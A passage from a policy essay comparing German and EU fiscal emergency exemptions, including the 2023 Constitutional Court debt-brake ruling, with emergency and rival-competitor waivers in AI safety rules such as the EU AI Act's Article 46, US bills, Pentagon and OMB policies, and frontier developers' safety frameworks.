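A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats took office in December 2021 and wanted to keep the permission to borrow. In early 2022 its majority changed the 2021 budget retroactively and transferred the €60 billion to the Energy and Climate Fund, a special fund outside the core budget. The government could then borrow the money in later years and spend it on better-insulated buildings, carbon-neutral transport and cleaner factories. This was more than four times what the debt brake normally allows the government to borrow in a year.

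Members of the conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU, challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. Such a challenge requires a quarter of the Bundestag, then 184 of its 736 members, and 197 signed. In November 2022 the court declined to restrict the use of the money while the case was pending. Its *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) declared the law void.

### What the judges required

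The judges gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023).

The first concerned the link between the emergency and the borrowing. The Court accepted that the pandemic was an emergency and was still harming the economy at the end of 2021. But a government may use emergency borrowing only to overcome or prevent the emergency, not to pay for general policies just because the suspended limit offers "a favourable opportunity".

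The government argued that public climate investment would also speed up the recovery, because it would encourage firms that had cancelled investments because of the pandemic to invest again. This is a respectable economic argument, and the judges did not rule it out in principle, but they found that parliament had not substantiated it.

Parliament must justify emergency borrowing more fully the longer a crisis lasts. The Court checks only whether parliament's reasoning is plausible and tenable, not whether the borrowing is necessary or proportionate, or whether parliament should have raised taxes first. This gives lawmakers wide discretion at the start of a crisis, when nobody knows much, but less as they gain time to think and can see the effects of earlier measures. If they keep borrowing, they must explain in increasing detail why the crisis continues, whether past measures worked and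 why new ones should work.

By early 2022 the pandemic was almost two years old, and the government's reasons were weak. In its explanatory memorandum, the government described earlier payments to the fund as "tried and tested" but reported no measurable results. It also did not explain why it had not used €60 billion that it had called necessary only months before. The fund's programmes dated from before the pandemic, which made them hard to present as a response to it.

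Whoever wants a renewal has to produce a new estimate of the probability that the emergency is real (p in the earlier numerical example), and each renewal requires more evidence than the last.

The Court's second reason was that emergency borrowing applies to one budget year at a time. Parliament must declare the emergency separately for each year, and any unused permission to borrow expires at the end of the year. Suppose the climate fund had borrowed €20 billion in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Under the government's method, all €60 billion would have counted towards 2021, when the limit did not apply, and nothing towards the years in which the state took on the debt. The judges said this would let a government "save up" emergency credit. If the emergency continued, parliament could declare it again and authorise the borrowing it needed then.

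The third reason was simpler. Parliament had changed the 2021 budget after 2021 was over, when it could no longer guide that year's spending.

The economist Uebelmesser (2023) wrote in *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget* that the ruling surprised many, and called it "very strict". The coalition had little guidance when it moved the money, because this was the Court's first authoritative reading of the debt brake, as the legal scholar Waldhoff pointed out in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*.

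The open-ended general clause of 2020 and the four-year defence exemption would both have failed the German standard of yearly decisions. But yearly decisions are awkward for long-term military orders, a problem Germany itself soon faced.

### What Germany did next

The fund lost €60 billion immediately, and the government had to cut spending or find the money elsewhere. The political scientist Emanuel Richter called it "a mid-size earthquake for the coalition", according to Clean Energy Wire. The ruling also threatened the 2023 energy subsidies, which the government had financed from another fund with credit authorised in 2022. In December 2023 the Bundestag therefore declared an emergency for that year too. The ruling was meant to keep emergencies exceptional, but it led directly to a fourth consecutive year of emergency borrowing. This time, however, parliament declared the emergency for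 the year in which the government borrowed.

*Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a think tank close to the CDU, argued that returning to the debt brake would give the state room to borrow in the next crisis. But the coalition could not agree on how to stay within the debt brake. In November 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted another emergency declaration, partly to fund aid to Ukraine. His finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused, and the coalition collapsed.

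In March 2025 the Bundestag changed the limit itself. It exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection outside it. The climate fund was to receive €100 billion of that, well over the amount it had lost in court. The CDU/CSU, whose members had brought the case, voted for the change.

The main cause was probably Germany's wish to rearm, because of Russia and because it was less sure of American protection, rather than the ruling. Germany had amended the constitution in 2022 to allow €100 billion of borrowing for its armed forces, more than a year before the judgment. But the judges had made the emergency exception nearly useless for rearmament. They ruled that a government may not use it for crises that were foreseeable long in advance, and each declaration would have covered only one year. Parliament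 could hardly borrow for a decade of rearmament without changing the constitution.

The resulting exemption has no end date, so it is a larger and more lasting departure from the limit than the €60 billion transfer would have been. But it needed two thirds of both houses of parliament, and its supporters had to defend it openly as a change to the rule. Lohmann's model recommends this kind of costly override. The 2022 transfer had been easier for the coalition, since it needed only an ordinary majority and an accounting change.

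Germany was still bound by the Pact after the constitutional change. According to StratPost's *EU Council clears Germany’s defence spending plans*, the Council gave Germany seven years to adjust its budget and activated the national escape clause for its defence spending.

No government has brought a comparable case over the EU's escape clauses. A member state can sue the Council, but a finance minister who may want an exemption later has little reason to challenge another country's. A challenge would also face a legal obstacle, because the Council activates the clauses by recommendation, and the Treaty generally excludes recommendations from review by the Court of Justice.

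### Whether bond investors held governments back in 2026

By mid-September 2026, three and a half months after the Commission proposed the energy exemption, only Italy and Greece had asked for it. Eighteen states had used the defence exemption. Euractiv's *Crise énergétique* attributed the difference to fear of the bond markets, citing analysts and officials. Governments were already paying their highest borrowing costs since the 2008 financial crisis, and investors might have taken a request as a sign that more debt was coming.

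Mujtaba Rahman of the consultancy Eurasia Group said governments were very worried that the markets would punish them, especially if they did not all activate the clause together. This fits Pench's explanation for the joint invitation to apply for the defence exemption in 2025. Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform thought that governments outside Greece and Italy worried more about the bond market than about the EU's rules.

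A Commission spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that some states might be able to fit the energy measures into their existing budgets and so saw no need for an exemption. Each government was free to choose. Some EU officials gave a more political reason, saying that the proposal had already achieved its main aim of placating Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who had criticised the Commission's response to the energy crisis in April.

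The market explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why Italy and Greece applied. They have the highest debts in the EU relative to GDP, so investors should have deterred them first. Italy applied despite having another reason to hesitate. Its deficit was 3.1% of GDP in 2025, and it had to activate the defence exemption before it could use the one for energy. Agence Europe's *European Commission to grant greater fiscal flexibility to certain EU countries* reported that this would complicate Italy's exit from the excessive deficit procedure.

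The comparison with defence is also weaker evidence than it looks. The energy exemption was much smaller, gave most states no extra room overall and excluded cuts in fuel tax. Governments had also had only a few weeks since the August guidelines to prepare a request. Demand may have been low simply because the offer wasn't very attractive. Higher interest rates probably discouraged some governments, but nobody has separated that effect from the others.

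Even if investors did hold governments back, they were judging whether a state would repay them, not whether the emergency was real. A heavily indebted country in a genuine catastrophe may therefore face a sharper rise in interest rates than a richer one with a weak excuse. In 2020 some governments might have been unable to borrow enough without the European Central Bank's bond purchases. Pressure from investors is weakest when interest rates are low, as in 2021, and can be harmful in the emergencies that escape clauses are meant for.

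### Why the German check worked

The constitutional judges could stop the transfer because German law gave them a standard to apply and gave others the right to bring a case. The emergency exception required a declaration for a particular year and, as the Court read it, reasons that judges could examine. The limit was in the constitution, so the coalition could not override the ruling with its ordinary majority.

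The check also depended on which parties were in opposition. The CDU/CSU had been in government when parliament first authorised the €60 billion, and it sued only after losing office. The other opposition parties together fell short of the 184 members required to bring the case. If the CDU/CSU had stayed in power and moved the money itself, the Court might never have applied the same legal standard to the transfer.

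The judgment came 21 months after the law, and the government could use the fund in the meantime. This delay was a weakness, but it was tolerable because much of the money remained unspent and parliament could replace the money the state had already committed.

Expert advice carried more weight in this case than it has in Brussels. The chair of the independent advisory board that monitors German public finances gave evidence at the hearing, as did a representative of the federal audit office. The Federal Constitutional Court said it would judge parliament's reasoning in light of the views of economists and public finance researchers. A German government that ignores such advice therefore risks losing in court. The Commission and the Council could ignore the European Fiscal Board in 2022 and again in 2026 without having to answer its arguments before a body that could overrule them.

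## Emergency exemptions in AI rules today

Most frontier AI safety rules contain no emergency exemption that a court could examine as the German judges did. The EU's AI Act has a detailed one, but it applies to a different class of AI. The emergency powers in recent US bills restrict developers rather than release them from duties. Clauses that loosen safety duties appear mostly in rules for the government's own use of AI and in company policies. Under these, the organisation that wants an exemption usually decides whether to grant it.

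### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk based on its use, such as hiring staff, controlling borders or sorting emergency calls. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Article 46* lets a national market surveillance authority allow a system into use while that assessment is still under way.

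The authority needs a justified request and "exceptional reasons" of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The last ground is fairly broad, because a government could call many large factories key assets. The authority can approve only specific systems, and only within its own country. AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the exemptions in those laws instead.

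Article 46 lets a provider finish proving compliance later, but the authority may approve a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The Pact's general escape clause, by contrast, relaxed the substance of the rules but not the reporting. Accepting late proof is reasonable in an emergency if the authority can quickly judge the system itself. An authority with few technical staff may have to rely on what the provider tells it, in which case nobody independent has examined the system.

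The exemption lasts for "a limited period" during the assessment, which the provider must complete without undue delay. The law sets no maximum length. A provider whose system is already in use has less reason to hurry, so the authority has to keep pressing for the result. The Commission's 2021 test for ending the budget exemption had a similar weakness.

### The urgent route and the right to object

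Police and civil protection agencies can start using an unassessed system before requesting authorisation if the situation is urgent for exceptional reasons of public security, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. For example, a civil protection agency could start using such a system to rank emergency calls after an earthquake. It must then request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the authority refuses, the agency must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

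That last rule is stricter than the budget clauses, which never required a government to give money back. It works well for a risk score that nobody has acted on yet, but it can't undo actions already taken, such as sending an ambulance to the wrong street. The deadline is also vague. In urgent cases, the same Act lets police start using live facial recognition before they have authorisation, but requires them to request it within 24 hours.

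The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about each authorisation, though it may leave out sensitive operational data from law enforcement. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the law treats an ordinary authorisation as justified. If another state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaks EU law or rests on a mistaken view of the system, the Commission consults the country that issued it and hears from the companies involved. If the Commission then finds the authorisation unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

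This arrangement is better than the one for budgets in an important respect, because the Commission has the final word and, unlike the ministers in the Council, doesn't need an exemption itself. But an exemption counts as approved if nobody objects within 15 days, which is a short time to examine a technical system in another country. Other governments may not bother if the system operates only there. The Article schedules no further review after the 15 days, and it doesn't require anyone to inform the public.

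### A delay that was not an emergency exemption

Article 46 has hardly any record of use, because it lets providers get permission to finish a conformity assessment late, and legislators have postponed the duties that require one. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which member states' ambassadors confirmed on 13 May 2026, moves the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028.

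The reasons were administrative, not an outside shock. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. According to the text, this made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The institutions that had to prepare the system were largely responsible for the lateness. The postponement is therefore a delay in the sense used here and is not evidence that emergency exemptions spread.

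The postponement still matters to anyone worried about the rules being loosened. A company that had prepared for August 2026 gained little over one that had waited, and both now have reason to expect another postponement if the standards are late again. To their credit, legislators changed the date openly, by amending the law. The same package also tightened the Act in places, for example by banning systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

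### Frontier models and national security

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent of Article 46. One reason is that there is no conformity assessment to postpone, since a provider doesn't need a certificate before launching a model. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it passed the computing threshold, and can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. Both arguments have to concern the model itself, so a pandemic or a war would not be a ground for either.

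A government that wanted a frontier developer to skip its evaluations in an emergency would therefore have few lawful options. Legislators could amend the Act, which takes months at best. More likely, the developer would breach the Act and the Commission would choose not to enforce it. The Pact had the same gap in 2008 and 2009, before it gained a general escape clause.

The Act also excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them (Article 2(3)). This exclusion requires no emergency and never expires. If a system also serves civilian purposes, the Act still applies to those uses. Frontier developers usually sell the same underlying model to banks, hospitals and armed forces, so a defence contract probably doesn't release a developer from its duties for the model as a whole, though it may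 remove the military system from the regulator's oversight.

### State laws and the governor's general powers

California's SB 53 has no provision for lifting a developer's duties in an emergency. Its closest provisions apply at all times. Lawful federal government activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, and developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

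An exemption from an AI statute can also come from another law. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor suspend a regulatory statute during a state of emergency if strict compliance would hinder or delay the response. SB 53 is probably such a statute. The condition would be hard to meet for most of its duties, since publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident rarely delays disaster relief. It would be easier to meet if the state urgently wanted a model that the developer had not finished assessing. No independent body has to confirm the governor's judgement beforehand. California's state of emergency for the pandemic lasted from March 2020 to February 2023, although the governor withdrew many of the individual orders earlier.

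New York's governor could presumably suspend the RAISE Act under a comparable law with tighter terms. A suspension can last up to 30 days, and the governor may extend it by up to 30 days at a time after reconsidering the facts. The order may depart from the suspended statute only as far as necessary, and the legislature can cancel it. New York adopted these terms for emergencies such as storms and epidemics, but they are stricter than those of any clause written specifically for AI.

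### What the July FRONTIER Act would and would not relax

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, contains no emergency waiver of a developer's duties. It does contain four other kinds of flexibility, and some of them could have much of the effect of a waiver.

The most carefully drafted exemption covers secret deployments. A developer normally has to publish a report on a new model's risks before or at the time of release. If a customer has access under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security, the developer may delay publication until it first releases the model without such obligations. It must still send the report to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time of the confidential deployment. The developer therefore does the same work on the same schedule, but fewer people see the report. The weakness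 is that the bill sets no deadline for publication, so the public could wait years for the report if the model stays confidential.

A less obvious source of flexibility is the standard for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A model that helps to design vaccines has larger expected benefits during a pandemic, so safeguards that were inadequate beforehand might become adequate. The ordinary rule therefore already includes the comparison of pB with H from the earlier numerical example.

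Such a standard has advantages over a waiver. Nobody has to declare an emergency, and the organisation making the judgement is independent of the industry, at least formally. The organisation must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information invalidates its earlier approval. As the emergency fades, the extra benefit should drop out of the next assessment. But the public would find the adjustment hard to see, because it would appear as one higher estimate in a redacted report. A formal waiver shows when the authorities relaxed a rule and why.

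The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which models and companies the Act covers. Each increase must be consistent with the purpose of covering those that present catastrophic risk, and it takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. That is too slow for a sudden crisis, but the power could release some companies from the Act permanently without any claim of emergency.

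Federal enforcement is also discretionary. The Attorney General "may" sue a developer that breaks its duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but does not have to. The drafters partly offset this discretion by letting state attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports bring their own cases. A federal suit would put a later state suit on hold, but federal inaction would not, so a president could not spare a developer simply by telling the Justice Department not to sue.

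### Emergency powers that tighten the rules

The July bill is much more explicit about emergencies in which the government restricts a model. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order followed by a final one, which together could restrict a model for 135 days before the first renewal. A second provisional order against the same activity would require materially different circumstances.

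The developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met its conditions or the imminent catastrophic risk was gone, and a federal court could set aside a final order. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and the Secretary would publish final orders and renewals with redactions. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it harder to improvise an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, depending on the grounds the government gave.

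The EU's budget exemption had none of these terms in March 2020. Developers have a strong reason to seek such limits on orders against them. The bill doesn't offer relief, so nobody has a comparable reason to seek limits on it.

The newer bills take the same approach. Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act draft, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, and they describe powers to block models but mention no waivers that loosen duties. A short comparison could easily omit a minor clause, so this is good evidence of the bills' emphasis but weaker evidence that they contain no waivers. Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary could halt models almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, developers would have few of the duties they might want waived.

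Under the draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would set the limits on the growth of capabilities, and a regulator that sets such a limit can usually change it. In an international crisis, CAISI would therefore come under pressure to use its ordinary decisions to let American developers move faster, and a formal waiver might not be needed. The executive can likewise usually change requirements that it alone imposes. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Unless a statute fixes that date, the White House can move it without meeting any legal test.

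### Waivers for the government's own AI

Rules on how the US government uses AI contain waivers. The best known is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons rather than frontier models specifically. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapon systems before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

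The waiver does not cover the legal review of the weapon. That review is a clear example of a minimum duty, because a lawyer has to consider whether the weapon complies with the law of war even in the most pressing case. But the directive does not define urgent need in any detail, set a maximum duration for a waiver or require the department to tell the public about one. The department that wants the weapon also decides whether to grant the waiver, though at a high enough level that an ordinary programme manager can't obtain one quietly.

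In January 2026, an AI strategy memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department a broader option by setting up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements that hold up AI projects. The aim was speed in general, because the department saw itself in a race with other countries. An urgent-need waiver lets a commander have one system early, while the standing board can waive such requirements whenever they delay an AI project. A race also provides no natural date for ending the exception.

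Civilian agencies work under memos from the White House budget office. The April 2025 memo, M-25-21, requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a specific application after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that following the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations.

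The first ground is sensible, since a testing rule could do harm if it kept a working fraud detector or flood warning offline. The second is easier to meet than an emergency standard, and an agency that is short of staff might meet it every year. The memo does have better disclosure rules than the Pentagon's directive. The chief AI officer, who grants the waivers, must report each one to the budget office within 30 days, keep a central record and publish a summary. Outsiders can therefore count the waivers and see who uses them, which is the minimum needed to tell whether they have become routine. But the officer works for the agency that asked for the waiver and often has the job of promoting AI there as well.

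### Rival clauses in company policies

Companies' own policies add a trigger that the Pact lacks, the behaviour of a competitor. The evaluation group METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for updates to the policy itself, so every company could change its commitments.

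OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

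There is a reasonable argument behind it. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a careless competitor's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than they did before. The public announcement also gives critics something to examine. But OpenAI applies the test itself, and it may badly want to release the model. Staying above the rival is also a low minimum. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, OpenAI's safeguards stand at 8 and the rival's at 3. OpenAI could go down to 4, and a third company with the same clause would then have a case for relaxing its own safeguards. If the careless rival later improved, the clause would not oblige OpenAI to return to 8.

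Anthropic had a looser version in Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the one METR listed. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind was vaguer still in the February 2025 version of its framework, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

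In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3, which no longer promises to hold back a model whenever the company can't put the required safeguards in place on its own. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The change in effect made the exception for rivals part of the rule. Germany made a comparable change to its defence spending rules in 2025, but that required a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament, while Anthropic needed only its own approval.

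These clauses also weaken laws that rely on company policies. A company that relaxes its safeguards under a clause in its published framework is still following that framework, as SB 53 requires. It can also argue that it has not modified the framework and so owes the state no justification. The largest developers would have found it harder to satisfy the July FRONTIER Act in this way, because an outside organisation would have judged whether their safeguards were adequate as well as whether they had followed their own policies.

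### Withdrawal for extraordinary events

Some proposals for an international treaty on advanced AI borrow their exit clause from nuclear arms control. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events. Other governments can dispute its reasons but can't overrule its decision.

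Withdrawing from a treaty differs from using an exemption because it ends every duty under the treaty at once, including inspections, and has no return date. North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little a notice period may achieve. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of notice remained. Other governments disputed this but could not bring North Korea back into the treaty.

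For AI, a rival's progress would be the obvious extraordinary event to cite, so a withdrawal clause would act as a rival clause for states. The drafters still have a strong reason to include one, since few large powers would sign a treaty they could never leave. However, a government with a less drastic problem has no lesser form of relief to request.

### The clauses side by side

Of the clauses below, only New York's emergency law sets a fixed limit on how long a release from duties can last without renewal. Article 46 is the only one that lets an authority outside the applicant's own government or company examine the reasons and overturn the decision.

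| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What is lifted | Time limit | Publicity and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or health | National market surveillance authority | Completing the conformity assessment before use | Until the assessment is finished | Other states and the Commission have 15 days to object; the Commission decides |
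| Article 46, urgent route | Urgent public security reasons or an imminent threat to life or safety | Police or civil protection authority, at first | Prior authorisation as well | Until the authority rules on the request | Use stops and outputs are discarded after a refusal |
| New York emergency law | A disaster in which compliance would hinder the response | Governor | State laws, as far as necessary | 30 days, renewable | Executive order, which the legislature can cancel |
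| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Senior review of autonomous weapons, but not legal review | None fixed | No duty to publish |
| Budget office memo M-25-21 | Higher overall risk, or an impediment to critical operations | The agency's chief AI officer | One or more minimum practices | None fixed | Report to the budget office and a public summary |
| OpenAI framework, Version 2 | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Part of the safeguards | None fixed | Public announcement |
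| Non-Proliferation Treaty wording | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | The withdrawing state | All duties | Permanent, after three months' notice | Statement to the other parties and the Security Council |

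## How far the budget record carries over to AI

The AI clauses now in force are too new to show whether exemptions from safety rules spread, so for now the evidence has to come from older cases such as the Pact. The argument that exemptions become routine has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Emergencies that put pressure on the rule keep coming.
2. The people who grant exemptions gain from them, or get the blame for refusing.
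3. An exemption is harder to end than to start.
4. Each grant makes the next one easier to claim.
5. Exemptions therefore become routine.

The conclusion isn't certain to follow, because a well-written rule or a stubborn official may resist the pressures described in the premises. A small calculation shows how those pressures combine. Let s be the chance that an exemption starts in a year when none is in force, and e the chance that an existing one ends in a given year. If both stay constant, an exemption will be in force s/(s + e) of the time in the long run. The values below are invented.

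| Assumption | s | e | Share of time with an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few claims, quick endings | 0.10 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Endings become harder | 0.10 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Claims also become easier | 0.20 | 0.25 | 44% |

Two fairly modest changes raise the share from a sixth to almost half. But a high share doesn't prove abuse, since it would also be high in a decade with many real disasters.

### Recurring emergencies

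Europe has had three large shocks since 2020: the pandemic and the energy crises of 2022 and 2026. Almost every emergency costs money and so puts pressure on budget limits. AI safety rules are less exposed, because a flood or a bank failure seldom gives anyone a reason to skip a model evaluation. Those rules come under pressure when people urgently need a model that its developer isn't ready to release.

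Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and predicted that it would face similar challenges again.

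Progress in AI produced both the threat and the remedy in Anthropic's case, whereas government borrowing does not cause epidemics. Each large advance in AI may therefore bring a new claim of urgency, which makes recurring emergencies at least as plausible for AI as for budgets. However, Anthropic does not describe any waiver of a safety duty. It held back the general release and chose the first users itself. Emergencies can recur without creating much demand for exemptions if the ordinary rules let a developer act quickly enough.

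### Who gains and who gets the blame

Ministers in the Council vote on exemptions they may need themselves. The Commission has no national budget to relieve, but it depends on governments' cooperation. In May 2026 Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, formally asked the Commission for more room to protect households and businesses from energy prices, and Agence Europe describes the June offer as partly a response to such requests. *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on 9 November, the day the Council agreed to Italy's exemption, Valdis Dombrovskis called compliance with the rules "imperative" for their credibility.

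Some governments had the opposite interest. A diplomat told Euractiv of worries that too much flexibility would make other countries' debt less sustainable, and thought the EU should be glad that few had used the energy option. The Council still approved the requests from Greece and Italy.

An AI regulator may belong to a government that wants to use the model under review, although it would not be easing a limit on its own budget. It also faces more blame for refusing a model during an epidemic, when the public can point to patients who died, than for allowing a risky model that happens to cause no harm, because few people notice the risk.

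The most prominent American decision of 2026 doesn't fit this pattern. Officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 almost as soon as they learned of a way around its safeguards. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 more dangerous than other models. In Sexton's view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but it was treated very differently. The administration later lifted the controls on Fable 5 without explaining what had made the model safe.

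These officials apparently feared blame for a release more than blame for a refusal. One order is limited evidence, but it suggests that the premise for AI should be only that officials have their own interests, which can work for or against a particular developer. Sexton calls the current decisions "relationship-driven" and warns that political choices might let more dangerous models reach the market. Favouritism is harder to correct for than a steady bias towards leniency, which a regulator can offset by setting a stricter test for everyone.

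### Starting and stopping

The general escape clause took ten days to activate and stayed in force for 45 months, including a year's extension granted after output had recovered. The legal exemption ended on the announced date, but much of the spending continued. In June 2025, the European Fiscal Board found that many countries still had larger structural deficits than their pre-pandemic averages. A year later, it reported that most member states had not fully reversed their pandemic budget expansions (European Fiscal Board, 2026). The Board has also criticised the "extensive interpretation" of the national clause for defence and recommended that governments plan for permanently higher defence spending.

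For AI, the difficulty of reversing an exemption depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, which is faster than any finance minister could cut pensions. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and ending the exemption does not change what people can do with them.

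Access also tends to widen while it is useful. Two months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to eventually need the most advanced tools. There was good reason to expand access, since attackers were likely to have similar models soon.

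However, the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to repairing them. By late May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. The count was early, and many of the new partners could repair their own code. Still, finding more flaws adds less protection when repairs lag behind. In the earlier numerical example, this means B can fall while p stays high. An authority reviewing such an exemption would therefore need to ask both whether the threat still exists and whether the extra access still helps.

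### Whether one grant leads to the next

The energy exemption is the best evidence for a precedent effect, because the Commission built it on the defence exemption. Governments soon wanted more. Euronews published *Greece urges EU to loosen fiscal rules as energy crisis deepens* (2026) on 1 October and *Meloni asks Brussels for fiscal leeway as energy shock squeezes Italy* (2026) a day later. The Council had not yet approved either country's use of the June offer. The European Fiscal Board had warned that granting exemptions whenever there is political pressure to spend strengthens the notion that "there are no trade-offs in fiscal policy".

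However, the use of the general clause from 2020 to 2023 evidently did not entitle governments to the same treatment in the next crisis. In March 2026 the Commission declined to reactivate the clause, and by mid-September only Greece and Italy had asked for the energy option. Emergency aid for households and businesses had reached only 0.1% of EU GDP by June, while the IMF put the 2022 measures at 2.2%, according to Agence Europe. The comparison is rough, since it covers a few months of one response and a much longer period of the other, and the two shocks differed. Still, if each grant simply made the next one easier, claims should have kept growing. Precedent seems to have worked mainly by widening an exemption that already existed.

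Demands for equal treatment could widen AI exemptions in the same way. The Commission offered Estonia and Latvia extra room for energy spending so that states that had used their full defence allowance would not miss out. Rival developers would press hard for the same treatment, since a company may lose customers every week that a competitor's model is available and its own is not. Sexton considers equal treatment essential to any workable safety regime, and a regulator that respects this principle will find it hard to give relief to only one developer.

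Published results could have the opposite effect. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. A regulator can use such figures to compare the next applicant's promises with what earlier access achieved and refuse a weak claim with more confidence. C, the harm from encouraging later claims, might then be small or even negative.

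### Why AI exemptions could do more harm

Debt usually builds slowly. The European Fiscal Board expects euro-area debt to exceed 90% of GDP in 2027, and forecasters, ministers and investors have been able to follow the increase for years. A government that has borrowed too much can still raise taxes or cut spending, however painful that is. If criminals steal a dangerous model or use one to make a pathogen, governments may have no comparable way to reverse the damage.

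Small risks also add up. Suppose each exemption carries an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. After 20 exemptions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An authority that judges each request separately sees only a 1% risk each time and may never consider the combined risk.

AI also lacks a clear counterpart to the bond market. In November 2026, Dombrovskis could point to wider gaps between governments' borrowing costs as a sign of concern about some countries' finances. Investors were an unreliable check on exemptions, but interest rates at least give a public signal every day. No price reliably rises when an AI developer skips an evaluation. The developer's share price or insurance premiums might react, but shareholders care mainly about profits, and much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people with no stake in the company.

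Safety is also harder to measure than a deficit. Sexton writes that deeming a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview. By 12 June it had released Fable 5. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the weakness Amazon's researchers found made the model unsafe, and no agreed figure could settle it. A regulator can more easily check whether a developer has filed a report or given outside testers access. It can therefore verify that a developer has resumed its duties, but not that the risk has returned to its earlier level.

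### Competition as a permanent emergency

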